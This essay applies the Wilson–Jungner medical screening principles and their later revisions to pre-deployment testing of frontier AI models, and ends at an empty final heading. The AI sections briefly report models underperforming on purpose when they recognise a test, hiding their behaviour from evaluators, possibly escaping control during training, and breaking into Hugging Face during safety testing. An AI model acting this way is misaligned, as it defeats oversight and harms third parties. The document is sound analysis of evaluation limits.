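# The Wilson–Jungner screening principles applied to the testing of frontier AI models

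## Screening and the ten principles of 1968

Screening means testing people who show no sign of a disease, in order to find those who need closer examination or treatment. A mammogram is screening when it is offered to every woman over fifty, but not when it is ordered because a woman has found a lump. The best-known guide to when screening is worth doing is a list of ten principles that J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO). Wilson was a medical officer at the Ministry of Health in London, and Jungner ran the clinical chemistry department of a hospital in Gothenburg. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policy-makers, dates the modern era of screening from their book.

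Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, now do something that resembles screening. Before release, they test a model that has so far harmed nobody for capabilities and tendencies that could lead to severe harm. Wilson and Jungner wrote for clinics and public health departments, so applying their principles to AI models is an argument by analogy, which may hold for some principles and fail for others.

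### Why testing healthy people needs a stronger case

In *Primum Non Nocere and the Quality of Evidence*, the American family physician Robert Ewart (2000) argued that screening should meet a higher standard than the care of patients who ask for help, for whom a doctor does the best that current knowledge allows. Most people who accept an invitation to a screening test do not have the disease, so most of the harm falls on healthy people, who have more to lose than the sick. The doctor also initiates the screening, without the patient having asked for it, and in Ewart's view whoever initiates an action bears more of the responsibility for what follows.

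The costs and harms of screening are immediate, but the benefit may be decades away. A patient in their forties may take blood-pressure drugs for 20 to 40 years to prevent a stroke that most people with high blood pressure never have. The benefit also shows up only in statistics. A surgeon can usually tell whether removing a gall bladder relieved a patient's symptoms, but nobody can know whether finding a particular cancer six months early helped that patient.

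Ewart compared the two standards of evidence to those used in court, with ordinary care needing a balance of probabilities, as in a civil case, and screening needing something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt. He quoted the epidemiologists Cochrane and Holland, who wanted "conclusive evidence" that screening can change the natural history of a disease (its course without intervention) in a significant proportion of the people screened.

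WHO cites a British estimate that for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited to breast cancer screening every three years, 4 avoid dying of breast cancer and 13 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. The second outcome, called overdiagnosis, is not a laboratory error, because the cancer is real. Belgian estimates for women in their sixties are 4 deaths avoided and 4 overdiagnoses. Doctors cannot tell which women belong to which group, so they offer treatment to all of them.

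The standard of evidence for screening is disputed. Ewart wanted randomised controlled trials wherever possible, and criticised the Canadian and American task forces on preventive care for accepting fairly low-quality evidence in some circumstances. Yet he judged cervical smears "probably good" from population data, without any randomised trials. His rule seems to be that a programme should wait until someone has obtained the best evidence possible.

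His argument is explicitly limited to competent adults who are screened by doctors for their own benefit. Screening began with other aims. In a talk included in Teeling-Smith's *Surveillance and Early Diagnosis in General Practice* (1966), Wilson described American health officers at the port of Boston at the end of the nineteenth century, who picked out immigrants with tuberculosis or trachoma, an eye infection, as they filed past. The officers turned those people away to protect public health and public funds, and accepted the hardship to the individual. Wilson thought that for infectious disease, protecting the community was still the real justification for the cost. Where that is the aim, a programme has to show that it makes the community safer, rather than that it benefits the person tested.

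### The ten principles

Wilson and Jungner offered their list as a guide to planning and said they had chosen the word "principles" "for ease of description rather than from dogma". Three of their terms recur throughout. The condition is whatever the test looks for. Its latent stage is the period when a test can detect it but it has not yet done harm. Case-finding is screening done in order to treat the people it finds. The list below summarizes the principles and gives the mistake each is meant to prevent.

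1. The condition should be an important health problem. This keeps effort away from trivial findings. Importance does not require frequency: phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is extremely rare, but the consequences are very serious unless doctors find and treat it very early in life.
2. There should be an accepted treatment. Without one, a programme mostly alarms people. Mass chest X-rays did find lung cancers before patients reported symptoms, but in at least one survey those patients had little or no better prospects than the ones who came in coughing.
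3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. Otherwise a programme finds people and leaves them in a queue. Wilson reckoned in 1965 that following up every positive eye-pressure test for glaucoma would swamp Britain's eye services.
4. There should be a recognisable latent or early symptomatic stage. If nobody can detect the condition before it declares itself, as with multiple sclerosis at the time, screening has nothing to find.
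5. There should be a suitable test. The risk is a test that is easy to run and bad at its job. Eye pressure is again the example: one survey found as many glaucoma patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure.
6. The test should be acceptable to the population. People stay away from tests they dislike or distrust, and the ones who do turn up may need it least. In a Baltimore project only 29% of the invited sample attended, and they were the people less likely to need medical care.
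7. The natural history of the condition should be adequately understood, including its passage from latent to declared disease. Doctors who lack this knowledge may treat changes that would never have progressed.
8. There should be an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients. Many measurements show no natural gap between the healthy and the ill, and without a policy one doctor starts lifelong treatment on a result that another ignores.
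9. The cost of case-finding should be in balance with spending on medical care as a whole. Screening competes with everything else. Nine tests in Cortland County, New York, cost $14.55 a head in 1960, at a time when a British general practitioner received about $3 a year for all the care of one patient.
10. Case-finding should be a continuing process. One-off screening "weeks" and "fairs" cannot catch anybody who falls ill the month after.

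The list has no scoring rule and no limit on how many principles a programme may fail and still go ahead. Wilson and Jungner called the ability to treat "perhaps the most important" of the ten, but the principle requires only an accepted treatment, which need not be an effective one. Wilson told his Oxford audience that he had been going to say "treatment of accepted value", but changed his mind because few conditions had a treatment of proven value, and because doctors have a duty to offer the accepted treatment to people who are plainly ill. Diabetes and glaucoma met the principle on those grounds, although nobody knew whether treating them early changed the outcome. A programme could therefore meet this principle on professional consensus alone, which is much less than Ewart later asked for.

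### Where the list came from

Most of the ten principles came from earlier American work. Schielen (2025) traced their sources in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*. In 1955 Morton Levin published ten criteria from a 1951 conference of the Commission on Chronic Illness, a United States body, and eight of them resemble principles in the 1968 list. In 1957 M. S. Blumberg published six questions about what makes a correct or mistaken test result valuable or harmful, and Thorner and Remein repeated them in a 1961 government monograph.

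Wilson collected these ideas in person. He toured the United States in April and May 1962 on a WHO travelling fellowship and talked with 97 of the 118 people he had hoped to see. His itinerary included Levin and Remein. On 7 July 1965, at a colloquium at Magdalen College, Oxford, Wilson presented ten points in what became their final order, as short phrases such as "Important problem" and "Continuing process". A full draft of the monograph was in the WHO library by May 1967.

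Schielen found precedents in the earlier papers for six of the ten principles: treatment, facilities, a suitable test, acceptability, a policy on whom to treat, and cost. In his comparison, the other four (importance, a latent stage, natural history and continuity) first appear in Wilson's own lists, though he suspects that a fuller reading would reveal precursors for some of these too.

He also concluded that Wilson probably wrote the entire monograph. He estimated that about 85% of it is attributable to Wilson and about 3% to Jungner, and that a third of its pages reproduce material from other publications. These percentages are his own judgement, nobody checked them independently, and neither Wilson nor Jungner left a statement about who did what. The circumstantial evidence is still fairly strong. Jungner's published work dealt with laboratory automation and chemical testing, and his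 large study, planned to cover 100,000 people in the Swedish county of Värmland, hardly appears in the book.

The ten principles omit some earlier criteria. Levin's first criterion was the scientific validity of the procedure. American papers from around 1950 proposed judging programmes by whether illness and death declined, which Wilson and Jungner repeated in their text but left off their list. Blumberg had also asked whether the purpose was to pick out healthy people, as when an army examines recruits or an insurer examines applicants. In that case, he noted, missed cases are very serious, while false alarms may not be. The ten principles leave this question out because they are about finding sick people in order to treat them. In a 2008 review, Andermann and colleagues collected the criteria that others had since added.

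### Screening tests, diagnostic tests and surveys

A screening test separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. A diagnostic test establishes, as nearly as medicine can, whether they have it. Wilson and Jungner regarded the difference as one of degree. A screening test has to be quick and easy, so they accepted that it may be wrong more often. HealthKnowledge's *Principles, methods, applications and organisation of screening for early detection*, a public health textbook page, lists the usual British pairs: a stool test for hidden blood leads to colonoscopy, and a cervical smear leads to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Ewart added that a screening test has no benefit by itself, and that any benefit comes from the whole programme of testing, follow-up and treatment.

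Wilson and Jungner drew a stricter line between case-finding and what they called a survey. Investigators running a survey use the same tests to learn how common a condition is and how it develops. They promise nobody treatment, although they do refer anyone they find to be plainly ill. Wilson and Jungner's example was the long-running Framingham study of heart disease. The organisers of case-finding do promise treatment, so they must decide in advance who counts as ill. To decide that, they need to know which early changes are abnormal, whether they get worse, and whether treatment stops them, and these are the questions investigators use surveys to answer.

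Tuberculosis screening had made the distinction easy to forget. It worked without a preliminary survey, but only because investigators had already spent many years working out how the early disease behaves. Diabetes and glaucoma had no such history of research, and the chance to do that research could be lost. Once doctors routinely treat early changes, withholding treatment from a comparison group looks unethical, so nobody can run the trial, and beliefs about the treatment pass, as Wilson and Jungner put it, "into the realm of folklore". They wanted the trials done quickly, before that happened.

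### How much a test result tells

A positive result indicates that the condition is present, and a clean result shows no sign of it. Either can be wrong, and four numbers measure how often.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Both are calculated from people whose true state is already known. Someone interpreting a new result does not know the person's true state, so they need the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the chance that a positive result is correct, and the negative predictive value is the chance that a negative result is correct.

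Wilson and Jungner illustrated the first pair with anaemia. Suppose that 20 of 100 women are anaemic, and the aim is to find every woman with 10 g of haemoglobin or less per 100 ml of blood. With a cut-off of 10 g, the screening test misses some anaemic women because measurement error puts their readings a little above 10 g. Raising the cut-off to 12 g catches most of them, but also flags more healthy women. The predictive values below are calculated from the same counts.

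| | Cut-off 12 g | Cut-off 10 g |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemic women flagged | 19 | 15 |
| Anaemic women missed | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy women flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy women cleared | 70 | 78 |
| Sensitivity | 19/20 = 95% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Specificity | 70/80 = 87.5% | 78/80 = 97.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 19/29 = 65.5% | 15/17 = 88.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 70/71 = 98.6% | 78/83 = 94.0% |

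At a cutoff of 12 g, about one flagged woman in three is healthy. At 10 g it is about one in eight, but the test misses a quarter of the anaemic women. With the same blood test, lowering the cutoff spares eight healthy women a false alarm but misses four more cases. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does, which the test doesn't measure. Wilson and Jungner generally preferred false alarms to missed cases. They thought a fairly high rate of false alarms tolerable in case-finding, whereas a missed case could mean disaster for the patient or, with an infectious disease, further spread.

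Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is. Writing *p* for that share:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the 12 g test is used on 10,000 women, of whom only 2% are anaemic, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 190 of the 200 anaemic women and 1,225 of the 9,800 healthy ones. The positive predictive value drops from 65.5% to 13.4%, so roughly six out of seven positive results are wrong. The negative predictive value rises to 99.9%, which is less impressive than it sounds because 98% of the women were healthy to begin with.

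### Testing AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing checks a frontier model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies before its release. The developer does most of it, since its staff have the fullest access to the model and control the timetable. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models, largely under voluntary agreements. Outside evaluators do some testing too. For example, METR, a research non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour.

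Much of the testing concerns biological and chemical weapons. Testers ask the model to plan or troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and sometimes compare what novices achieve with and without its help. To test cyber capability, they have it look for and exploit software flaws or try to break into simulated networks. To test autonomy, they give it long programming or research tasks to finish without human help. They test deception differently because they want to know what the model tends to do, and a model able to deceive may not do so when asked. They build situations in which misleading its overseers would serve one of the model's goals, and observe what it does. All of these tests depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do.

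In screening terms, the condition is a dangerous capability or tendency, and a positive result means that the model has the capability or shows the tendency. Most large developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires action. Staff compare the test results with the thresholds, and the company's leadership decides whether to release the model as planned, hold it back, or release it with safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or access for approved customers only. Outside testers report their findings but usually have no power to stop a release.

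## What the 2008 review changed

By 2008 more than 50 lists of screening criteria were in circulation, most of them variations on Wilson and Jungner's. Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues brought them together in a three-page review, *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (2008), which described how others had adapted the ten principles, listed ten newer criteria, and proposed a decision guide for using them.

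The review is sometimes called the "WHO revision", but it contains no claim that WHO adopted the new criteria as policy. It appeared in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* under the heading "Public health classics", and its first author, Anne Andermann, worked at WHO in Geneva. Her three co-authors worked in Quebec, two of them at the province's agency for health technology assessment. The team had already presented much of the work at a Quebec public health conference in 2005.

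Later writers have not treated the 2008 list as official either. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, counted it as one of 41 sets of screening principles. AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, part of a Canadian public health textbook, names the 2018 paper as the update of the 1968 criteria. The 2008 list is best read as four researchers' summary of what others had proposed.

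### The ten principles, adapted

The team analysed 52 documents and sorted their contents under 20 themes, ten for the 1968 principles and ten for material that did not fit them. *Adapting the Wilson and Jungner criteria for the genomic age*, a set of slides by Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues (2005), shows the old and adapted versions side by side.

| 1968 principle | Adapted version, 2005 |
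|---|---|
| 1. Important health problem | Common and/or serious health problem |
| 2. Accepted treatment | Accepted intervention, such as prevention, treatment or family planning |
| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | Infrastructure for education, testing, clinical services and programme management |
| 4. Latent or early symptomatic stage | The same, or an increased level of genetic risk |
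| 5. Suitable test | Unchanged |
| 6. Acceptable test | Acceptable test and acceptable programme |
| 7. Natural history understood | The same, including the natural history of gene carriers |
| 8. Agreed policy on whom to treat | Results sorted into positive, negative and indeterminate, with a defined process for each |
| 9. Cost in balance with other medical care | Economic evaluation as supporting evidence, never the sole criterion |
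| 10. Continuing process | Unchanged |

The first change mostly makes explicit what Wilson and Jungner had already accepted when they called phenylketonuria important despite its rarity. The second goes further, because if family planning counts as an intervention, a programme can screen for an untreatable disease on the grounds that parents may want to know before they have another child. The family then benefits, but the child who was tested may not.

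By 2008 the team had also specified that a suitable test needs analytical and clinical validity. Analytical validity is how accurately a test measures what it is meant to measure, such as whether a particular gene variant is present. Clinical validity is how well that measurement indicates who has the disease or will get it. A laboratory can detect a variant almost without error even when nobody knows how many of its carriers will become ill.

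### Ten criteria for the programme

Andermann and colleagues listed these as the criteria that had emerged since 1968:

- The programme should respond to a recognised need.
- Its organisers should define the objectives of screening at the outset.
- They should define the target population.
- There should be scientific evidence that the programme is effective.
- The programme should integrate education, testing, clinical services and management.
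- There should be quality assurance, with ways of minimising the risks of screening.
- The programme should ensure informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy.
- It should promote equity and give the entire target population access to screening.
- Its organisers should plan its evaluation from the outset.
- The overall benefits of screening should outweigh the harm.

Two of these, evidence of effectiveness and defined objectives, revive older American criteria that Wilson and Jungner had left off their list. Other items reflect changes in medicine and society: patients expected to make their own choices, a movement promoted evidence-based care, and health systems expected managers to answer for costs and quality.

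The number ten means little. The 2005 list treated quality assurance and evaluation as a single item, and it also included the involvement of consumers and family members, and separate consent for research. The last criterion, that the benefits should outweigh the harm, also differs in kind from the others, because all the other criteria, old and new, help somebody judge whether it is met.

All ten concern the programme, meaning everything from the invitation to the follow-up. Andermann (2010), in *Screening in the genomic age*, gave an example that shows why this matters. In 2004 the US Preventive Services Task Force strongly recommended testing every pregnant woman for hepatitis B at her first prenatal visit, but recommended against routine testing of the general population. The virus and the blood test are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different recommendations. When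 a pregnant woman tests positive, doctors can protect the newborn straight away. In the general population, infection was uncommon, vaccination had already cut the number of new cases, and the task force had no evidence that screening reduced cirrhosis, liver cancer or deaths.

Dobrow and colleagues classified 3 of the 10 principles of 1968 as concerning the programme or the health system around it, compared with 46% of all the principles in the 41 sets. They pointed out that this shift also changes who is competent to judge. Clinicians and epidemiologists can assess studies of a disease or a test, but evidence about programmes is thinner and depends more on local conditions, so assessing it also takes managers, economists, ethicists and members of the public. They worried that a committee that demands high-quality evidence and works from the 1968 list may give programme questions too little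 weight because the evidence on them is weaker.

### A complaint about the lists, and a decision guide

Even with a longer list, a committee must still decide what to do when a programme meets some criteria but falls short on others. Andermann and colleagues quoted R. J. Pollitt, who compared national newborn screening policies in 2006. Countries that all cited Wilson and Jungner had reached very different decisions, and Pollitt found "no generally accepted way of using these principles" as objective tools. Other critics had called the criteria too vague or theoretical to apply consistently.

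The team's answer was a guide with three levels of analysis, which it published in full in Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues (2011), in *Guiding policy decisions for genetic screening*. Cameron and Burton (2015), in *Genetic screening programmes*, a review for the British think tank PHG Foundation, described how the Quebec group's guide works. It has eight underlying principles, equity among them, and twenty criteria, which it groups under three questions:

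1. Do the benefits outweigh the harms for the individuals screened? The criteria here concern the disease and the ability to detect and treat it.
2. Will the programme work in this particular setting? Here the committee considers the needs and values of the target population.
3. Is it worth doing from society's point of view? This covers the population's priorities, the use of resources that could go elsewhere, and whether the programme is consistent with the underlying principles.

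The questions are nested, so the evidence for each becomes part of the analysis for the next. The committee records its evidence, the gaps in it, and the trade-offs it made. It bases its recommendation on the balance of benefits and risks, without predefined thresholds such as 90% sensitivity to get past the first question.

Two rare diseases of newborns show why a fixed threshold would be awkward. Cameron and Burton cited an estimate that around 25% of infants with MCADD, a disorder of fat metabolism, will never have symptoms. Treating them mostly means managing their diet. Krabbe disease, which destroys the nervous system, also varies in its course, but every child who tests positive needs monitoring, and treatment may involve a bone marrow transplant. A rate of overdiagnosis that is tolerable for MCADD could therefore be unacceptable for Krabbe disease.

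Andermann added that a government must decide whether to pilot a programme, whether to introduce it in full, and later whether to continue it. For the first two decisions, the government can answer yes, no or unsure, and if it is unsure, it gathers more data and decides again. For the third, it can also continue the programme while piloting changes. So a programme may be good enough to pilot but not to offer to everybody.

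This probably doesn't answer Pollitt's complaint about the lack of objective decision tools, because the guide leaves the weighing to the people using it. Two countries could follow it carefully and still disagree, although each could see where the other's reasoning differed. There is also little evidence of how well the guide works. Cameron and Burton reported in 2015 that groups in several countries had obtained it, but that there was no feedback yet on its use.

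### Later attempts

Dobrow and colleagues tried to settle which principles belong on the list. They found 367 distinct principles in English-language sets published between 1968 and 2015, and condensed them to 12. They then ran a Delphi process, in which experts rate statements separately over several rounds. The experts largely agreed that the 12 were important and did not name any that were missing, but they were less sure that the wording was clear. The panel was small. Of the 56 people invited, 18 took part in the first round and 12 in the second.

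Eight of the 12 principles in the 2018 paper correspond to principles from 1968. Three of the four new ones are that the programme is ethical and acceptable, that its benefits outweigh its harms, and that somebody monitors its quality. All three were already in the 2008 list in some form, so the 2018 paper confirms the direction of the earlier review more than it changes it. It differs in the detail, because several of its principles can be met with plans or work in progress. Where the infrastructure does not yet exist, "a clear plan to develop adequate infrastructure" is enough, and ongoing studies can substitute for existing evidence of net benefit.

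WHO's European office published its own guide for policy-makers, *Screening programmes*, in 2020. *Wilson and Jungner Revisited* (Schnabel-Besson, Mütze and colleagues, 2024), a Heidelberg study of 38 publications relevant to newborn screening, is the most critical of the later reviews. Many of the complaints it collected are about vague wording. Nobody has defined how important an "important health problem" must be, and a latent stage may last days or years. The reviewers concluded that repeated attempts to update the criteria had had no lasting effect on newborn programmes. Pilot studies that sequence newborns' genes look for a median of 480 gene-disease pairs, but have only about 50 in common.

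They also found a problem that better wording would not fix. Before screening starts, doctors know a rare disease mainly from the patients who became ill enough to reach them. Screening also finds people with mild or harmless forms, which changes the accepted picture of the disease. Nobody can therefore fully satisfy the principle on natural history in advance. Schnabel-Besson and colleagues wanted programmes to collect long-term data and keep revising their definitions and treatments. This is a demanding reading of the principle that case-finding should be a continuing process. Lewis, Brown and Bombard (2026) wrote in *Navigating ethical, legal and social implications in genomic newborn screening* that the people who run such programmes still need better tools.

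### How strictly the criteria apply

Some writers treat the lists as entry requirements. *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes* describes the 1968 principles as ten criteria that "should be met" before a programme starts. National bodies have sometimes been stricter than the 1968 principles. The 22 UK National Screening Committee criteria that Cameron and Burton reviewed included a requirement for evidence from high-quality randomised trials that screening reduces illness or death.

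Trial evidence is hard to require for rare diseases, because a country may have too few patients for a trial and withholding screening from a comparison group raises ethical objections. Cameron and Burton proposed accepting reasonable evidence instead, from comparisons of patients found by screening with patients found because they were ill. They also cited the argument that starting to screen for a rare disease often prompts a health service to agree on treatment guidelines and organise specialist care. Requiring these facilities before screening starts could therefore mean that they are never set up.

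By contrast, Burlina, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A New Approach to Objectively Evaluate Inherited Metabolic Diseases*, tried to turn the criteria into a scoring algorithm. To do so, they had to drop everything they considered neither clinical nor measurable, which removed the principles on facilities, treatment policy, cost and continuity, and all ten of the newer criteria. A country would still have to assess those matters separately, so even this score can only inform a judgement.

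On balance, the lists are prompts for judgement. Wilson and Jungner called theirs a guide and gave no scoring rule, the Quebec team declined to set thresholds, and Schnabel-Besson and colleagues took the vague wording of 1968 as a sign that the list was never meant as a checklist for choosing diseases. Organisers who fall short on a criterion should still be able to explain why the programme is worthwhile and what they are doing about the gap, and no explanation can justify a programme that does more harm than good. Likewise, if pre-deployment testing of AI models fails one of the principles, somebody needs to answer for that weakness, but the failure does not by itself show that the testing should stop.

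## Three views of what frontier AI testing is

Nobody seems to have published work that applies Wilson and Jungner's ten principles to frontier AI testing. Writers on that testing disagree about its purpose, which affects how the principles apply. Some regard it as an imperfect early warning, some as a source of false reassurance, and some think it should follow a different model. They were writing about AI testing in general, and the comparison with screening is mostly this report's.

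### Who is the patient?

In a screening clinic, the person examined is usually also the one who chose to come and the one who gains or suffers from what follows, as when a woman attends for a mammogram. In AI testing, these roles are separate. Testers examine the model, the developer decides whether to test and what to do about the result, and the public receives most of the protection.

The test is the part of screening that transfers most easily to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes an assessment as a set of structured tests in a given domain, followed by an analysis of the results.

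| In screening | In frontier AI testing | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | A capability or tendency that could lead to severe harm | Fairly well, though a disease harms its bearer and a dangerous capability harms other people |
| The test | Structured tests, then analysis | Well |
| The person examined | The model | Forced: the model has no health for the test to protect |
| The person who consents | The developer | Forced: nobody asks the people a dangerous model could hurt |
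| The person protected | The public | Forced for cancer, better for infectious disease |
| The treatment | Safeguards, restricted access, further training, or no release | Forced: these measures protect others and do not aim to benefit the model |
| The cost of a false alarm | The developer loses revenue, and users lose a useful product or wait for it | Forced: a withheld model is not a harmed patient |
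| The cost of a missed case | Harm to people whom nobody tested, possibly many at once | Forced for cancer, better for infectious disease |
| The population screened | A handful of new models a year | Forced: error rates and prevalence describe large groups |

Screening for infectious disease is the closest medical parallel, because its main aim is also to protect the community. Wilson and Jungner noted that the individual's interests carry a different weight there than in screening for chronic disease.

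The difference weakens Ewart's argument that screening needs stricter evidence because it harms healthy people. A safe model that wrongly tests as dangerous isn't harmed in a comparable way, and its developer and users mostly lose money and time. More false alarms are therefore tolerable, and missing a dangerous model matters more.

Testing can still hurt people. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The harm fell on a third party rather than on the developer or the models being tested.

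The separation of roles also affects how far the result can be trusted. A patient normally wants an accurate answer, but a developer, which usually runs the test itself, wants to release its product as well as avoid a disaster. The model may also behave in ways that undermine the test. *Testbed evals*, a forum post on test design, argues that artificial test set-ups used for regulation must withstand deliberate attempts to game them, a problem laboratories do not have with blood samples.

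### Testing as early warning

The case for testing the model itself is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous in an ordinary setting. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* pointed out that many governance proposals focus on where people use an AI system, as the draft EU AI Act did with its list of "high-risk" applications. A model that can help design a weapon can still do so when a company sells it as a homework assistant.

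In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers assess their models during training and immediately afterwards to find out which dangerous capabilities a model had, or could have, and how controllable it was. They recommended this even though they admitted that the methods were at an early stage and lacked many desirable features, such as consistency from one model to the next.

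Early warning also makes agreement easier. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, noted in a call for research proposals that this approach is compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can accept the same commitment as someone who expects them in thirty years. But these commitments depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy warned in the same call that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play.

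Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is an example of this approach. Ho and Berg (2025) explained in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the company has stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic cited Opus 4's growing knowledge of the subject and applied those protections as "a precautionary and provisional action", much as a doctor might treat a patient after a borderline screening result.

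*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a more general defence of testing. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, accepted the critics' complaints about how developers interpret safety tests, but rejected the conclusion that the tests are close to worthless. Kaur compared them to drug trials. Early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. The medical field responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claim, rather than giving up on trials. Kaur calculated that a clean result on a benchmark of modest size can be good evidence about common harms, but that no benchmark of feasible size can provide good evidence about sufficiently rare ones. For those, Kaur would require other kinds of evidence.

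But developers test frontier models largely because of rare and catastrophic harms, where Kaur's own results are least encouraging. A test may be the best evidence available and still not be good enough for the decision that depends on it. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared much of the work on such tests to a fallacy: "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." Its example was a model's economic or scientific impact, which depends so much on the surrounding society that tests of the model alone cannot measure it well. The post was explicitly meant to raise concerns, not to settle the matter.

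An alarm that sometimes works is still better than no alarm, provided that people do not take its silence to mean they are safe.

### Testing as false reassurance

Critics doubt that people will be so careful. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) presents their case most fully. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. They argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. The failure shows only that these testers, using these tools, did not get it to succeed.

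Their best example is from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Researchers on a Google project called Naptime then ran the same model with better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

How much this matters depends on who might cause the harm. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at bringing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose those advantages if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

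A model acting on its own is a harder case. It might use abilities no human tester had found, or recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model trained on material very different from a human education may be capable of others.

Barnett and Thiergart also questioned the timing of testing. Developers hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear early enough to give them time to prepare, but nothing guarantees that they will. Testing after training may also be too late, because a powerful model with harmful aims could escape control during training or while the company is using it internally. The Hugging Face breach was much smaller than the event they feared, but it showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

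They concluded that tests "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken" but should not be the main basis for policy. They still supported testing, and wanted outside auditors to have the same access as developers. They also wanted red lines set far more cautiously than would be necessary if tests were reliable. A developer whose model crossed one would stop until it could make a principled case for safety. They said they had no adequate answer to the question of what would make advanced AI safe.

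The Cold Takes blog post *AI safety seems hard to measure* makes a related criticism. It contrasts AI with car safety, where engineers can test a design, change it if it does badly, and be fairly confident in it if it does well. It argues that a good result from an AI system doesn't show whether the developer has made the system safe or merely good at hiding what it does, which the post calls the Lance Armstrong problem. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* applies the criticism to companies' published policies. It says that the companies have not outlined an adequate strategy against catastrophe, and invites those that think the risk is acceptably low to give numerical estimates.

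Wilson and Jungner summarised American papers from around 1950 that raised this objection to medical screening, warning that mass testing might spread "a false sense of security" and lead a community to neglect other medical care. Barnett and Thiergart use the same phrase about AI regulation.

Their argument is strong for models acting on their own and weaker for misuse by amateurs, as they partly concede. The Naptime figures support both sides. The first testers missed most of what the model could do, but later testers found it. Better testing therefore reduces the error, though nobody can tell how much remains.

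Some developers accept the basic limitation. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* says that standard evaluations normally can't feasibly test for all the rarest risks, and offers a method of predicting them instead. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that tests can inform release decisions, although models will face a much wider range of conditions in use than in tests. The two camps therefore agree on much of what tests can measure, and disagree more about whether a developer may treat a clean result as permission to release a model.

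### Testing as a survey

If nobody yet knows what the early stages of a dangerous capability look like, present testing may be closer to a survey, which is done to gain knowledge rather than to guide treatment. The UK's AI Security Institute described its mission in a similar way when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, before February 2025. It aimed to give governments an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety, and called model evaluation a new and rapidly evolving science. The institute did not use the medical term "survey", and the argument that follows is an inference from Wilson and Jungner.

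Wilson and Jungner warned against combining a survey with case-finding, and diabetes shows why. One study of people over 21 found that about 16% had "diabetes" by a commonly accepted blood-sugar criterion, which implied a rate of about 13% among all adults in England and Wales. Nobody knew whether most of these people needed treatment. Investigators running a survey could admit this and randomly allocate borderline cases to treatment or no treatment to find out, but doctors running a case-finding programme had to tell each person whether they were ill. Wilson and Jungner wanted everyone involved in a survey, including the public, to understand that it was experimental.

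AI developers use the same tests to learn how dangerous capabilities develop and to decide whether to release a particular model, so they have to choose capability thresholds before they know enough to justify them. Wilson and Jungner also thought it hard for general practitioners to organise randomised trials among their own patients, and preferred universities because they were detached enough from daily practice to stay objective. By the same reasoning, a company is badly placed to study its own product while trying to sell it.

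Their solution applies less well to AI testing than their description of the problem does. They suggested that case-finding programmes set a high bar for calling anybody ill and leave borderline cases to the surveys. Barnett and Thiergart instead want a low bar for calling a model dangerous. This is probably because an untreated borderline diabetic mostly risks their own health, while a borderline model released without safeguards puts other people at risk.

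Another problem with using the survey as a justification is that a frontier model reaches the public only because its developer decides to release it. By contrast, the people in the Framingham heart study would have faced the risk of heart disease whether or not anyone studied them. A developer can honestly say that it is still learning from its tests, but that is a poor reason to release the model.

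### Testing as product approval

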